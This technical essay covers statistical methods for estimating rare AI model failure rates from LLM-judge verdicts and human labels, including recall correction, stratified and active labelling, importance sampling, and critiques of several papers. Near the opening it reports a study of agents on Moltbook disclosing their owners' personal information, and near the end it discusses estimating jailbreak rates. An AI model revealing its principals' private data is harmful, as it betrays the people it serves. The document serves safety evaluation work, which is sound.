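Evaluators often check a judge by reading a random sample of what it passed, and the result is easy to misread. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did such a check in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, where they wanted to know how often agents on Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, reveal personal information about their owners. Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to lean towards not flagging when uncertain, judged 44,588 posts and flagged 9,601. People then read 361 random posts that the judge had passed and found six disclosures. Luo and colleagues call this 1.7% a false negative rate.

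The 361 posts are a sample of everything the judge passed, so 6/361 is a false omission rate, not a false negative rate (the miss rate). The paper also gives enough information to calculate the miss rate. The judge rated 6,220 of its flags high-confidence and 3,381 medium-confidence, and people confirmed 331 of the 376 high-confidence flags they checked and 132 of the 224 medium-confidence ones.

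| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures caught | 6,220 × 331/376 + 3,381 × 132/224 | about 7,470 |
| Disclosures missed | 34,987 × 6/361 | about 580 |
| Miss rate | 580 / (580 + 7,470) | 7.2% |
| Recall | 7,470 / (580 + 7,470) | 93% |
| Recall, high-confidence flags only | 5,480 / (580 + 7,470) | 68% |

The miss rate is thus about four times the reported figure. Recall is still good, though six cases are few, and the exact 95% interval for 6/361 is compatible with a recall between about 86% and 97%. (The paper's appendix counts 34,987 unflagged posts, which fits the totals, while its main text gives 33,480. The smaller number would barely change the result.)

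The last row matters more for the study's findings. Luo and colleagues use only high-confidence flags in their main analysis, which they describe as conservative. This leaves out almost a third of the disclosures. They report disclosures in 14.0% of posts, whereas the checks imply about 18%.

The two "false positive rates" in the paper, 12.0% and 41.1%, are also mislabelled. They are the shares of flagged posts that people rejected, or one minus precision. The judge wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless posts. The mislabelling did not harm the paper's robustness test, which randomly reclassified 1.7% of unflagged posts as disclosures, because 1.7% is a false omission rate and the test correctly applied it to unflagged posts.

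Lawyers face the same situation when software sorts a large collection of documents for a lawsuit and sets aside those it considers irrelevant. Reviewers draw a random sample of the discarded documents, called an elusion sample, and the share of these that are relevant is the elusion rate. This is the same as the false omission rate, and calculating recall from it also requires the number of relevant documents that the software selected. In the Moltbook data, an elusion rate of 1.7% corresponds to a recall of 93%. If software selected only 1% of a collection, all of it relevant, the same elusion rate would mean a recall of about 37%.

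In the combined bound, the 1,999 or so unflagged outputs among the human labels serve as the elusion sample. An evaluator needs far more of these labels when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, Luo and colleagues would have needed about 125 unflagged posts with no disclosures, taking the number of caught disclosures as known. If a judge has caught failures in 0.1% of outputs, the same claim requires about 27,000 unflagged outputs with no failures.

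## Assuming or measuring the judge's recall separately

Measuring recall by labeling random outputs takes many labels when failures are rare, because nearly all of the labels go to acceptable outputs. A developer may have a better source, such as failures gathered through adversarial testing or experience with the same judge on a similar task. The developer can then divide the judge's flag rate by a recall figure from such a source to correct for missed failures. The result can be far more precise than a prediction-powered estimate, but it will be biased if the recall figure is wrong.

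### Dividing by the recall

The judge flags a share q = πs + (1 − π)u of all outputs. Solving this for the failure rate π, with the observed flag rate J in place of q, gives

estimate = (J − u) / (s − u)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the standard example, the estimate is 0.05%/0.5 = 0.1%.

If the developer knew s and u exactly, the only uncertainty would come from J. With 200,000 verdicts, J has a standard error of 0.005 percentage points, and dividing by 0.5 doubles it to 0.010. The human labels alone have a standard error of 0.071. To match 0.010 by labeling a random sample, people would have to grade about 100,000 outputs.

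Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derive the variance when the analyst knows both rates and also uses the human labels. In large samples it is the human-only variance divided by 1 + (N/n)ρ², where ρ² is the squared correlation between label and verdict. In the standard example the divisor is about 51. Without known rates, even an ideally tuned estimate has a divisor of about 2, because the 200,000 verdicts add much less information when the recall is unknown.

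When failures are rare, the estimate is much more sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate u than to errors in the recall s. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an error of 0.01 percentage points in u shifts the estimate as much as an error of 10 percentage points in s. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable outputs and the developer estimates u from the 2,000 human labels. That estimate has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. Dividing by s raises this to 0.14, twice the standard error from using the human labels alone. If people check every flag, as in the combined bound, the developer doesn't need u and can divide the rate of confirmed flags by s.

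### Estimating recall from the same labels

In the standard example, the human-labelled sample often gives no useful estimate of the judge's recall. In 37% of samples, it contains no failure that the judge caught, so the formula divides by zero or is undefined. In another 23%, the judge caught every failure that people found, so estimated recall is 100% and the corrected estimate equals the raw flag rate.

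With no false alarms and many verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen correction has a large-sample variance (1 − s)/s times that of the human-only estimate, where s is the judge's recall. For the prediction-powered estimate at full weight, the factor is 1 − s. At 50% recall the correction therefore does no better than ignoring the judge, and below 50% it does worse. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that when recall and the false-alarm rate come from the same labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate never has a lower large-sample variance than the original prediction-powered estimate, and the two variances are equal only for a perfect judge.

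Each of their simulations had 2,000 items, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. The judges had a recall of 60%, 70% or 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, 30% or 40%. For the worst judge, with 60% recall and a 40% false-positive rate, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from power tuning.

They also compared the methods on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. When a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair of models had labels, the 90% Rogan–Gladen intervals for a win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. Power tuning gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, with coverage close to 90%.

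The true win rates there were between 45% and 52%, and the lowest simulated rate was 10%. The variance ordering holds in large samples whatever the rate, but the good coverage of the tuned intervals doesn't carry over to a rate of 0.1%.

Much of the width comes from dividing by s − u, which magnifies every error in the numerator when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that corrected estimates can degrade sharply as s − u falls, and notes that epidemiologists have long warned against applying the correction indiscriminately.

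### A certification test that models the judge

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relationship in a three-step test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit t.

1. Estimate s and u from the human-labelled sample.
2. Calculate the flag rate that a model failing at exactly the limit would produce: t′ = u + (s − u) · t.
3. Certify the model if its observed flag rate J is below

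t′ − 1.645 · √[t′(1 − t′)/N + t² · s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − t)² · u(1 − u)/n₀]

n₁ is the number of failures among the human labels, and n₀ is the number of acceptable outputs among them. The three terms under the root are the uncertainty in the flag rate, in recall and in the false-alarm rate.

Suppose the limit is 0.2% and the judge caught one of the two failures that people found. Then t′ is 0.1%, the square root is 0.071%, and the threshold is about −0.02%. No flag rate can be below that, so the test cannot certify the model. If the judge caught every failure that people found, estimated recall is 100% and the formula includes no uncertainty about it. The threshold rises to 0.18%, and the observed flag rate of 0.05% is well below it, so the model passes.

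If samples with no labelled failure count as uncertified, the test certifies the model in about 27% of all samples from the standard example. In nearly all of these, the judge happened to catch every failure. If the true failure rate were 0.2%, exactly at the limit, the test would still certify the model about 14.5% of the time, almost three times the nominal 5%. The paper's human-only test certifies the model only when people find no failures, which happens in 13.5% of samples when the true rate is 0.1% and in 1.8% when it is 0.2%.

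This conflicts with the abstract's claim that the framework "theoretically guarantees finite-sample Type-I error control" (a Type-I error here means certifying a model that fails too often). Theorem 5.1 only bounds the error by the nominal level plus a term of order 1/√N + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀, with an unspecified constant. With two labelled failures, 1/√n₁ is 0.71, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Reducing 1/√n₁ to 0.1 takes 100 labelled failures, or about 100,000 random labels at a failure rate of 0.1%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the normal approximations may lose precision for rare failures, and they suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future remedy.

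Theorem 5.4 gives the condition under which the judge makes certification more likely than the human labels alone, for large samples:

(s − u)² > [t² · s(1 − s)/π + (1 − t)² · u(1 − u)/(1 − π)] / [π(1 − π)]

With no false alarms and rare failures, this reduces to

s/(1 − s) > (t/π)²

| Limit as a multiple of the true rate | Recall needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 50% |
| 1.5 | above 69% |
| 2 | above 80% |
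| 5 | above 96% |
| 10 | above 99% |

The requirement rises with the limit, t, because the test multiplies the uncertainty in recall by t. When a model is very safe, people also find few failures from which to estimate recall, and the human labels alone can show that its failure rate is far below the limit. False alarms make the requirement harder to meet. At a limit of twice the true failure rate, a judge with 90% recall meets it only if its false-alarm rate is below about 0.45 times the failure rate. No judge meets it if its false-alarm rate equals the failure rate.

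The proof calculates the human-only test's threshold from the true failure rate, whereas the paper defines that test with a threshold calculated from the limit. The difference doesn't affect the condition as the number of labels grows. But with 2,000 labels and a limit of twice the true rate, applying the same normal formulas to the defined test gives a break-even recall of about 52% instead of 80%. Neither figure is reliable with two labelled failures, because both assume that the tests have their intended 5% error rate.

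Feng and colleagues tested the method in conditions much more favourable to a normal approximation. In their synthetic experiments, the failure-rate limit was 25%, the true rate ranged from 1% to 50%, and each of 1,000 trials had 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts. A model at the limit would produce about 25 labelled failures. All the methods kept false certifications to 5%. The judge-based test beat the human labels alone when recall was high and false alarms were rare, but prediction-powered tests usually did better still. Only a version given the judge's true recall and false-alarm rate beat every other method, and Feng and colleagues call the difference the "oracle gap".

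Similar patterns appeared on two datasets of toxic and hateful comments and on SafeRLHF, a collection of model responses with human safety labels. The one real failure rate that the paper gives is 41%, for a small language model that classifies hate speech. In an example with that model, people labelled 25 tweets and found eight errors, and the judge caught all eight. The judge also wrongly flagged nine of the 17 correct classifications, an estimated false-alarm rate of 53%. But it flagged only 45% of the large sample, so the Rogan–Gladen estimate would have been −17%. The test certified the classifier's error rate as below 30%. A developer can guard against this by checking that the estimated rates are compatible with the observed flag rate before using them.

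### Limits on recall

A developer who cannot give an exact recall figure may still be confident that it lies in some range. Shen and colleagues' constrained maximum likelihood method accepts such ranges. It searches for the values of π, s and u that make all the human labels and judge verdicts most probable, keeping s and u within the given limits.

They tested a version that sets the limits from the human labels, using the central 75% of each rate's Bayesian posterior under a uniform prior. In the standard example, one caught and one missed failure give a recall range of 22% to 78%. This range has no effect because it contains the best-fitting value, 50%. If the judge caught the only failure that people found, the range is 35% to 94%, and the estimate is about 0.05% when the truth is 0.1%.

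The range for the false-alarm rate is a bigger problem. Its lower end is 0.007% even if people find no false alarms among 1,998 acceptable outputs, so the method has to assume a few. For the typical sample, this lowers the estimate from 0.100% to about 0.093%. Shen and colleagues prove that when failures are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate causes far more bias than an equal error in recall.

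On the toxic-comment data, the method's average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of power tuning, a reduction that would otherwise take about 10% more human labels. A version that estimates the rates separately for outputs grouped by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 23% on the same data and by more than 30% on SafeRLHF, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. These results measure only the accuracy of the estimate, so they don't establish that a bound built from it would be valid. Shen and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover setting the limits with the same labels used in the likelihood.

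Limits from outside the sample can add information. Feng and colleagues also tried this, restricting their estimates of the judge's recall and false-alarm rate to fixed ranges. The test then certified acceptable models more often, especially with fewer than 50 labels. Their tightest ranges lay within 1% to 5% of the judge's true rates, which a developer would not know. They suggest basing the ranges on experience with the same judge on similar tasks, and warn that the test may certify too many unsafe models if true recall is below the assumed minimum.

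### Recall measured on collected failures

The most direct outside evidence about the judge's recall is a set of known failures. A developer can collect outputs from adversarial testing or past incidents, or have a model write synthetic ones, and ask people to confirm that each is a failure. The judge then grades the set, and the fraction it marks as failures is an estimate of its recall.

Suppose the judge flags 50 of 100 collected failures. The recall estimate then has a relative error of about 10%, and so does a count of 100 confirmed flags among the 200,000 outputs. The two errors are independent, so the corrected failure rate has a relative error of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 14%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that error is 0.014 percentage points.

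| Method | Standard error (percentage points) | Random human labels with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.071 | 2,000 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 0.050 | 3,960 |
| Division, recall from the same 2,000 labels (large-sample formula) | 0.071 | 1,960 |
| Division, recall from 20 collected failures | 0.024 | 17,000 |
| Division, recall from 100 collected failures | 0.014 | 50,000 |
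| Division, recall known exactly | 0.010 | 100,000 |

By the same formulas, division beats the prediction-powered estimate once the developer has more than about four collected failures.

The upper bound on the failure rate also improves. With 100 confirmed flags, the upper limit on the rate of caught failures is 0.0608%, with a 2.5% chance of being too low. The judge caught 50 of 100 collected failures, which gives an exact lower limit on recall of 39.8%, with a 2.5% chance of being too high. Dividing the first limit by the second gives a 95% upper bound of 0.153%, about half the human-only bound of 0.314%. This bound can fall below 0.243%, the limit for any bound valid without assumptions about recall, because it assumes that the judge catches natural failures at the same rate as collected ones.

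### When natural failures are harder to catch

Suppose the judge catches 50% of the collected failures but only 25% of the natural ones. It then flags about 50 of the 200 failures among the 200,000 outputs, or 0.025% of outputs. Dividing that by the 50% recall measured on the collected failures gives an estimate of 0.05%, half the true rate of 0.1%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.033% to 0.067%. With ten times as many verdicts and collected failures, it would run from about 0.045% to 0.055%, so extra data would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

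The next table shows the result for other values, when the true rate is 0.1% and the judge flagged 50 of 100 collected failures.

| Recall on natural failures | Confirmed flags | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 150 | 0.15% | 0.221% |
| 50% | 100 | 0.10% | 0.153% |
| 25% | 50 | 0.05% | 0.083% |
| 10% | 20 | 0.02% | 0.039% |

If the judge's recall on natural failures differs from the recall that was assumed or measured separately, the estimated failure rate is off by the ratio of the two. The typical upper bound falls below the true rate once recall on natural failures is less than about 31%.

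The wrong correction is still competitive on average squared error alone. In the 25% case, its typical error is 0.051 percentage points, compared with 0.061 for the prediction-powered estimate at full weight and 0.071 for the human labels. The prediction-powered estimate becomes more accurate at about 3,000 labels, because its error shrinks with more labels and the correction's bias does not. A team that needs a rough figure might accept that bias, but a developer certifying a model should not.

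The judge's recall on a collected set of failures can differ from its recall on natural failures, even if it catches each kind of failure at the same rate in both. Suppose it catches 80% of explicit failures and 20% of subtle ones. Its recall is 50% on a collection with equal numbers of each, but 25% on natural failures if only one in twelve of those is explicit. Adversarial testers and synthetic data may well over-represent explicit failures, since those are easier to think of and to confirm.

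Measuring recall separately for each type can fix this, and the developer does not need to know the natural mix of types in advance. In the example, people would sort the 50 confirmed flags into about 13 explicit and 37 subtle failures. Dividing these counts by the judge's recall on each type, 0.8 and 0.2, gives about 200 failures, the correct total. The method cannot help with a type that the collection lacks or that the judge never flags.

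The recall estimate also depends on how people found the failures. If half of them came from outputs that the same judge had flagged, that half is certain to count as caught. A judge with 50% recall would then appear to have 75%, and the estimated failure rate would be 0.067%. User-reported failures occur naturally and do not depend on the judge, but users report only what they notice and object to.

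Gao's experiment with added refusals is direct evidence that recall depends on the form of a failure. A developer who measured Phi-3.5-mini's recall on the original responses and applied it to a model that always apologises before complying would get an estimate 39% too low, because the added refusals reversed 39% of the correct verdicts. Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena data contain weaker evidence. When people preferred Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.2 chose it too in 82% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% of comparisons with Qwen3-235B. Each figure is based on a few dozen labelled comparisons or fewer, so chance could explain the difference. Chen and colleagues leave shifts between the labelled and judged data to future work, and Shen and colleagues do the same for applying judge error rates from one task to another.

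A developer can state the recall that a claim assumes. With 100 confirmed flags, the 95% upper limit on the rate of caught failures is 0.059%. The failure rate is therefore below 0.2% if the judge catches at least 30% of natural failures. Readers can decide whether 30% is plausible for this judge and this kind of failure.

Testing the assumption directly requires natural failures that people found without the judge's help. The 2,000 random labels contain about two. The judge would have a 56% chance of missing both if its recall were 25%, and a 25% chance if its recall were 50%, so such a sample can hardly distinguish the two. The developer needs 23 natural failures to have an 80% chance of rejecting a recall of 50% at the 5% level when the true recall is 25%. Finding them takes about 23,000 random labels at a failure rate of 0.1%. Those labels alone would give an upper bound of about 0.14%,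 slightly lower than the 0.153% that the developer would have obtained from the 100 collected failures.

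## Choosing which outputs people label

When people label outputs at random, nearly every label goes to an ordinary output. If the judge gives each output a suspicion score as well as a verdict, people can label suspicious outputs more often, and the analyst can weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling. The score can come from the probabilities a language model assigns to each verdict, or from a number the model gives when asked. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used one method with a Mistral judge and the other with a Qwen judge.

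### Strata and weights

Suppose the analyst divides the outputs by score into groups, called strata. Stratum h holds a known share W_h of all outputs, and people label n_h of them at random and find x_h failures. Then

estimate = Σ W_h · x_h/n_h

A failure found in a thinly labelled stratum counts for more because it stands for more outputs. The estimate is unbiased however badly the score predicts failures, as long as every stratum gets some random labels. If a share f_h of the outputs in stratum h are failures, the variance is

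Σ W_h² · f_h(1 − f_h)/n_h

For a fixed total number of labels, Neyman allocation makes this as small as possible:

n_h proportional to W_h · √[f_h(1 − f_h)]

When failures are rare, people should label each stratum at a rate proportional to the square root of its failure rate, so a stratum that fails a hundred times as often as another should be labelled at ten times the rate.

In the standard example, suppose people check the judge's 100 flags and spend their 2,000 labels on the 199,900 outputs it passed. Suppose also that the 5% of passed outputs with the highest scores contain 90 of the 100 missed failures. The failure rate is 0.9% in that top stratum and 0.005% in the other 95%. With 1,000 labels in each stratum, the standard error is 0.027 percentage points, compared with 0.050 for the prediction-powered estimate with random labels. Random human labeling alone would need about 13,800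 labels to reach a standard error of 0.027 points.

The next table shows other ways to divide the 2,000 labels. The third column is for the case where the score is unrelated to misses, so the top 5% of outputs contain only 5% of the misses. The last column is the 95% upper limit on failures in the low-scoring stratum, as a share of all outputs, when people find none there.

| Labels in top 5% / other 95% | Standard error, 90% of misses in top 5% | Standard error, 5% of misses in top 5% | Limit on low-scoring failures |
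|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 1,900 (proportional) | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.150% |
| 813 / 1,187 (Neyman, if 90%) | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.239% |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.067 | 0.284% |
| 1,500 / 500 | 0.034 | 0.095 | 0.567% |

Dividing the labels in proportion to stratum size barely helps, even with a very informative score. It removes only the variance between strata, which is less than 1% of the total here because even the top stratum is almost entirely acceptable outputs. Nearly all of the gain comes from labelling the top stratum more heavily. If the score doesn't help locate the misses, heavier labelling there wastes labels, and an even split does little better than ignoring the judge, for which the standard error is 0.071.

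### A better estimate and a worse bound

The last column of the table rises as labels move into the top stratum. With an even split, the limit on low-scoring failures alone is 0.284%, almost as high as the typical human-only bound of 0.314% for all failures. Adding limits for the caught failures and for the nine misses that people would typically find in the top stratum brings the total to about 0.47%.

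A better way of combining the counts could lower that figure, but only to a limited extent, because the proof that unflagged failures limit any bound also applies to the low-scoring stratum alone. Even if that stratum contained no failures, a valid bound would have to exceed the true rate by at least 2.3 × 0.95/1,000, or 0.22 percentage points, in half of all samples. That puts the bound at about 0.31%, so half the labels have produced no improvement over the human-only bound.

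The normal interval's coverage rises from 63% with random labels to about 90%, because the top stratum usually supplies enough failures to give a reasonable standard error. But this depends on which stratum contains the failures the judge misses. Suppose another 0.1% of outputs have a type of failure that the judge always passes with a low score, so the true failure rate is 0.2%. In 35% of samples, the 1,000 low-stratum labels would include no failures of this type, and the estimate would stay near 0.1% with a narrow interval. A random sample of 2,000 labels would miss this type only 13.5% of the time.

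### When screening pays

Epidemiologists call this design a two-phase survey and use it to measure rare disorders. Everyone answers a cheap screening questionnaire, and clinicians then interview many of the people who screened positive and a small share of those who screened negative. In the AI case, the judge screens the outputs and people label the selected ones.

The variance formula shows how accurate the screen has to be. With two strata, flagged and passed, and Neyman allocation, the share of the human-only variance that remains is

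[√(s · u) + √((1 − s)(1 − u))]²

provided that the judge has graded far more outputs than people label. The failure rate cancels out exactly, so for a given recall and false-alarm rate the proportional gain is the same for rare and common failures. With randomly chosen labels, by contrast, rarity makes false alarms ruinous. The table compares the two for a judge with 50% recall and a failure rate of 0.1%. Each multiplier gives the number of random human labels, used without a judge, that one label is worth.

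| False-alarm rate | Multiplier, random labels with the best weight | Multiplier, Neyman allocation | Labels spent on flags, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 1.71 | 1.96 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 1.20 | 1.88 | 61 |
| 1% | 1.02 | 1.67 | 183 |

Suppose the judge has a false-alarm rate of 1% and flags roughly 2,100 outputs. If people label 183 of the flagged outputs and use the rest of their 2,000 labels on outputs the judge passed, the estimate is about as precise as it would be with 3,300 labels on randomly chosen outputs. The gain still cannot exceed a factor of 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of failures the judge catches. That limit is 2 here, and it remains because the failures the judge misses are as hard to find as before.

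The same formula applies to splitting the passed outputs by score. The top 5% act as a second, looser set of flags that catch 90% of the missed failures, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. This leaves 27% of the variance from misses.

Screening also costs money. Let c be the cost of screening one output relative to the cost of one human label, and let q be the share of outputs flagged, as before. If people check every flag and the analyst divides the budget optimally, screening beats random labelling when

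c + q < [1 − √(1 − s)] / [1 + √(1 − s)]

If the screen flags very few outputs and costs half as much as a human label, its recall has to exceed 89% for it to save money. The threshold falls to 56% if the screen costs a fifth as much as a label, and to 4% if it costs a hundredth as much. An automated judge is usually cheap enough to save some money, but cutting the total cost in half requires about 60% recall even when a verdict costs a hundredth as much as a label.

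### Stratified and active versions of the method

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combined stratification with the correction for judge bias. Their method computes a prediction-powered estimate within each stratum, using a separate weight λ for each, and averages the estimates, weighted by stratum size. They proved that if the analyst uses the same fixed λ in every stratum and allocates labels in proportion to stratum size, the large-sample variance is never higher than without strata. The best allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the label minus λ times the judge's prediction. This standard deviation is unknown in advance, so they estimate it from the judge's stated confidence.

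One study divided outputs into ten equal strata by the judge's scores and tested this on machine-written summaries, answers with cited sources, and galaxy images. On the summaries, 300 labels gave an interval about as narrow as 600 labels without the judge. Across the three datasets, stratification narrowed the interval by up to ten percentage points more than ordinary power tuning did, for example by 20% instead of 10%.

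Fisch and colleagues note that their coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. Separate weights are also harder to tune when failures are rare. In the standard example, a random sample of 2,000 labels contains one caught failure on average, and the analyst would have to estimate ten weights from it.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, chose individual items instead of strata. Item i gets a human label with probability a_i, and the estimate from M items is

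(1/M) · Σ [F_i + (Y_i − F_i) · ξ_i/a_i]

where ξ_i is 1 if people label the item and 0 otherwise. Dividing by a_i corrects for the unequal chances. The variance is

(1/M) · {Var(Y) + average of (Y − F)² · (1/a − 1)}

so the best labelling probability is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on items of that kind. In practice the analyst uses the model's uncertainty about each item.

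On opinion polls, census data and protein structures, this method matched the precision of randomly chosen human labels with 70% to 85% fewer labels. It needed 20% to 25% fewer labels than prediction-powered inference with randomly chosen labels on the polls and proteins, and more than 60% fewer on the census data. The 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time throughout.

The variance formula also shows that a missed failure with a very low judge score can get a very large weight, because the formula divides by a_i, its small chance of being labelled. In the standard example, uniform labelling gives each output a 1% chance, so a missed failure in the sample adds about 0.05 percentage points to the estimate. If its chance were 0.1%, it would add 0.5 points when people labelled it, but they rarely would, and the estimate would otherwise be too low.

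Zrnic and Candès address this by mixing in uniform labelling. If half of the labelling probability is uniform, every output has at least half the chance of being labelled that it would have under uniform labelling, so the variance can at most roughly double. The even split in the table above is close to this mixture, since it labels about 0.53% of the low-scoring outputs.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates noisy and the intervals wide. Poor scores probably also explain why such methods had low coverage on the fraud data described earlier.

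### How much of the gain survives a fair comparison

Liu and colleagues tested how much each part of these methods adds. As a baseline, they divided the items into ten strata by the judge's score, labelled items from each stratum in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels without using the scores again. They simulated labelling on three datasets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems, for which they estimated the share of answers that the cited evidence supported.

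On the preference data, the average squared error was 1.07 to 1.62 times as high without score strata as with score strata alone. Adding the best possible linear correction with the judge's scores reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, because the strata had already used most of the information in the scores. When failures are rare, strata with proportional allocation achieve almost nothing, and any sizable gain depends on allocating labels out of proportion to stratum size.

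Unequal allocation was also the riskiest step in the study. Allocating labels by the judge's uncertainty reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. For the system with the worst result, the judge was almost certain that the answers in its highest-scoring stratum were supported, but people agreed for only 77% of them. The allocation rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to five, although people's labels for its answers varied a great deal. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme before allocating labels raised the error in 26 of 27 configurations, while making them less extreme lowered it in 20.

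The more elaborate active methods did well against weak baselines but usually failed to beat a simple stratified average. Robust active inference beat the same procedure with outputs chosen for labelling at random for 18 of 19 systems, but it beat the stratified average for only four. A standard version of active inference beat the stratified average for seven.

An analyst can use a pilot sample to estimate how to allocate the remaining labels. Liu and colleagues used about a fifth of the labeling budget for a pilot, then averaged the pilot-based allocation with the judge-based one. The average gave a lower error than the judge-based allocation alone for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but for only one of eight preference configurations. Coverage of the 95% intervals on the question-answering systems fell to between 88% and 94%, partly because the pilot's results influence how much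 weight its own labels get. When failures that the judge misses are rare, a pilot would usually contain none, so it could not show which strata need more labels. In the standard example, a pilot of 400 random labels has an 82% chance of containing no missed failure.

### Changing the prompts

The methods so far choose among outputs that already exist. A developer can also change which prompts the model receives, so that it fails more often, and then correct for the change. This is importance sampling. If P is the ordinary distribution of prompts and Q is one that favours difficult prompts, the estimate from M prompts Z drawn from Q is

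(1/M) · Σ fail(Z) · P(Z)/Q(Z)

where fail(Z) is 1 if the model fails on the prompt and 0 otherwise. A failure on a prompt that Q makes ten times as likely as usual counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased if Q gives some chance to every prompt on which the model can fail.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied this to school-level arithmetic problems. They turned nine problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, generated about 100,000 versions of each, and tested three small models. They counted a failure when the majority vote of several answers was wrong. Failures clustered strongly. On one template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved a field with an area of 35 units.

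To find such clusters, they used the cross-entropy method. It starts with the uniform distribution over a template's values, collects the failures, and shifts the sampling distribution toward the values that appear in them, repeating this ten times. On the template with the field, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many inferences as this method to get an interval of the same width. The model's failure rate there was about 0.095%, very close to the rate in the standard example.

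The 156-fold gain was by far the largest, and it applied to the majority vote of 16 answers. Most gains were above 2, and a few were about 1. With a vote of four answers, the gain on the same template was only 1.06, because random errors were more common and less concentrated. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be less effective for single answers, which are what people usually get from a model.

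Grading was also easy because a formula gave the right answer to every problem, so a program could check each reply. For unsafe advice or subtle deception, people or a judge would have to grade the outputs, and the estimate would leave out any failures they missed.

Kim and colleagues used 99% normal intervals and calculated the standard error from the weighted failures. They drew 100 independent samples at each size and reported efficiency gains only for sizes where 98% to 100% of the intervals contained the reference value. A developer with one sample and no reference value could not apply that filter. The method also needs at least one observed failure to estimate where failures are. Nine pairs of model and template had no failures among the 100,000 versions with voting over eight answers, so the paper gives no gains for them.

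The paper gives an exact upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate for pairs with no failures, based on a million draws. Those draws reused stored answers to the same 100,000 or so problems, so the calculation counts repeated tests as new ones and the limit is probably too low.

### Failures outside the sampled region

If the learned distribution Q never drew certain prompts, failures on them would go undetected. Kim and colleagues prevent this by mixing Q with the ordinary distribution, which supplies 10%, 30% or 50% of the draws. Every prompt then keeps at least that fraction of its usual chance of being drawn. With a 10% mixture, though, a region that Q avoids is sampled only a tenth as often as it would be under uniform sampling.

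If M draws include no failures from that region, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its failures at 3/(0.1M) of all prompts, ten times the limit from uniform sampling. For a million draws this is 0.003%. The paper's interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the field template is 0.0953% ± 0.0014%, so the sample alone could not rule out hidden failures at a rate twice the interval's margin of error. Kim and colleagues could check coverage in this experiment because they had stored answers to every version of the problem, which a developer testing open-ended conversations would not have. If the developer had 2,000 human-graded outputs and drew half the prompts from ordinary traffic, the limit on failures outside the targeted region would be 0.3%, about the same as for the even split between strata.

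Importance sampling also requires the ratio P(Z)/Q(Z) for each prompt. If the prompts come from a log of real traffic, the developer sets the sampling probabilities and knows the ratio. If an adversarial tester writes new prompts, nobody knows how often users would have sent them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out this requirement and add that a search over prompts often finds none that trigger the rarest events, so the estimate is zero. For events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, they sampled the model's internal activations instead of its prompts, so their estimates depended on how well a fitted distribution matched the real activations.

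In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) break a rare probability into a product of larger ones that are easier to estimate. For jailbreaks, they estimate how often outputs fall in a suspicious region of a safety model's internal representations, then multiply by the region's precision and divide by its recall, both measured on labelled data. This relies on the same assumption as dividing a flag rate by a recall measured on collected failures. Their guarantee limits how far the estimate is likely to exceed the true probability. It therefore gives a lower limit on the failure rate, but a developer making a safety claim needs an upper limit.
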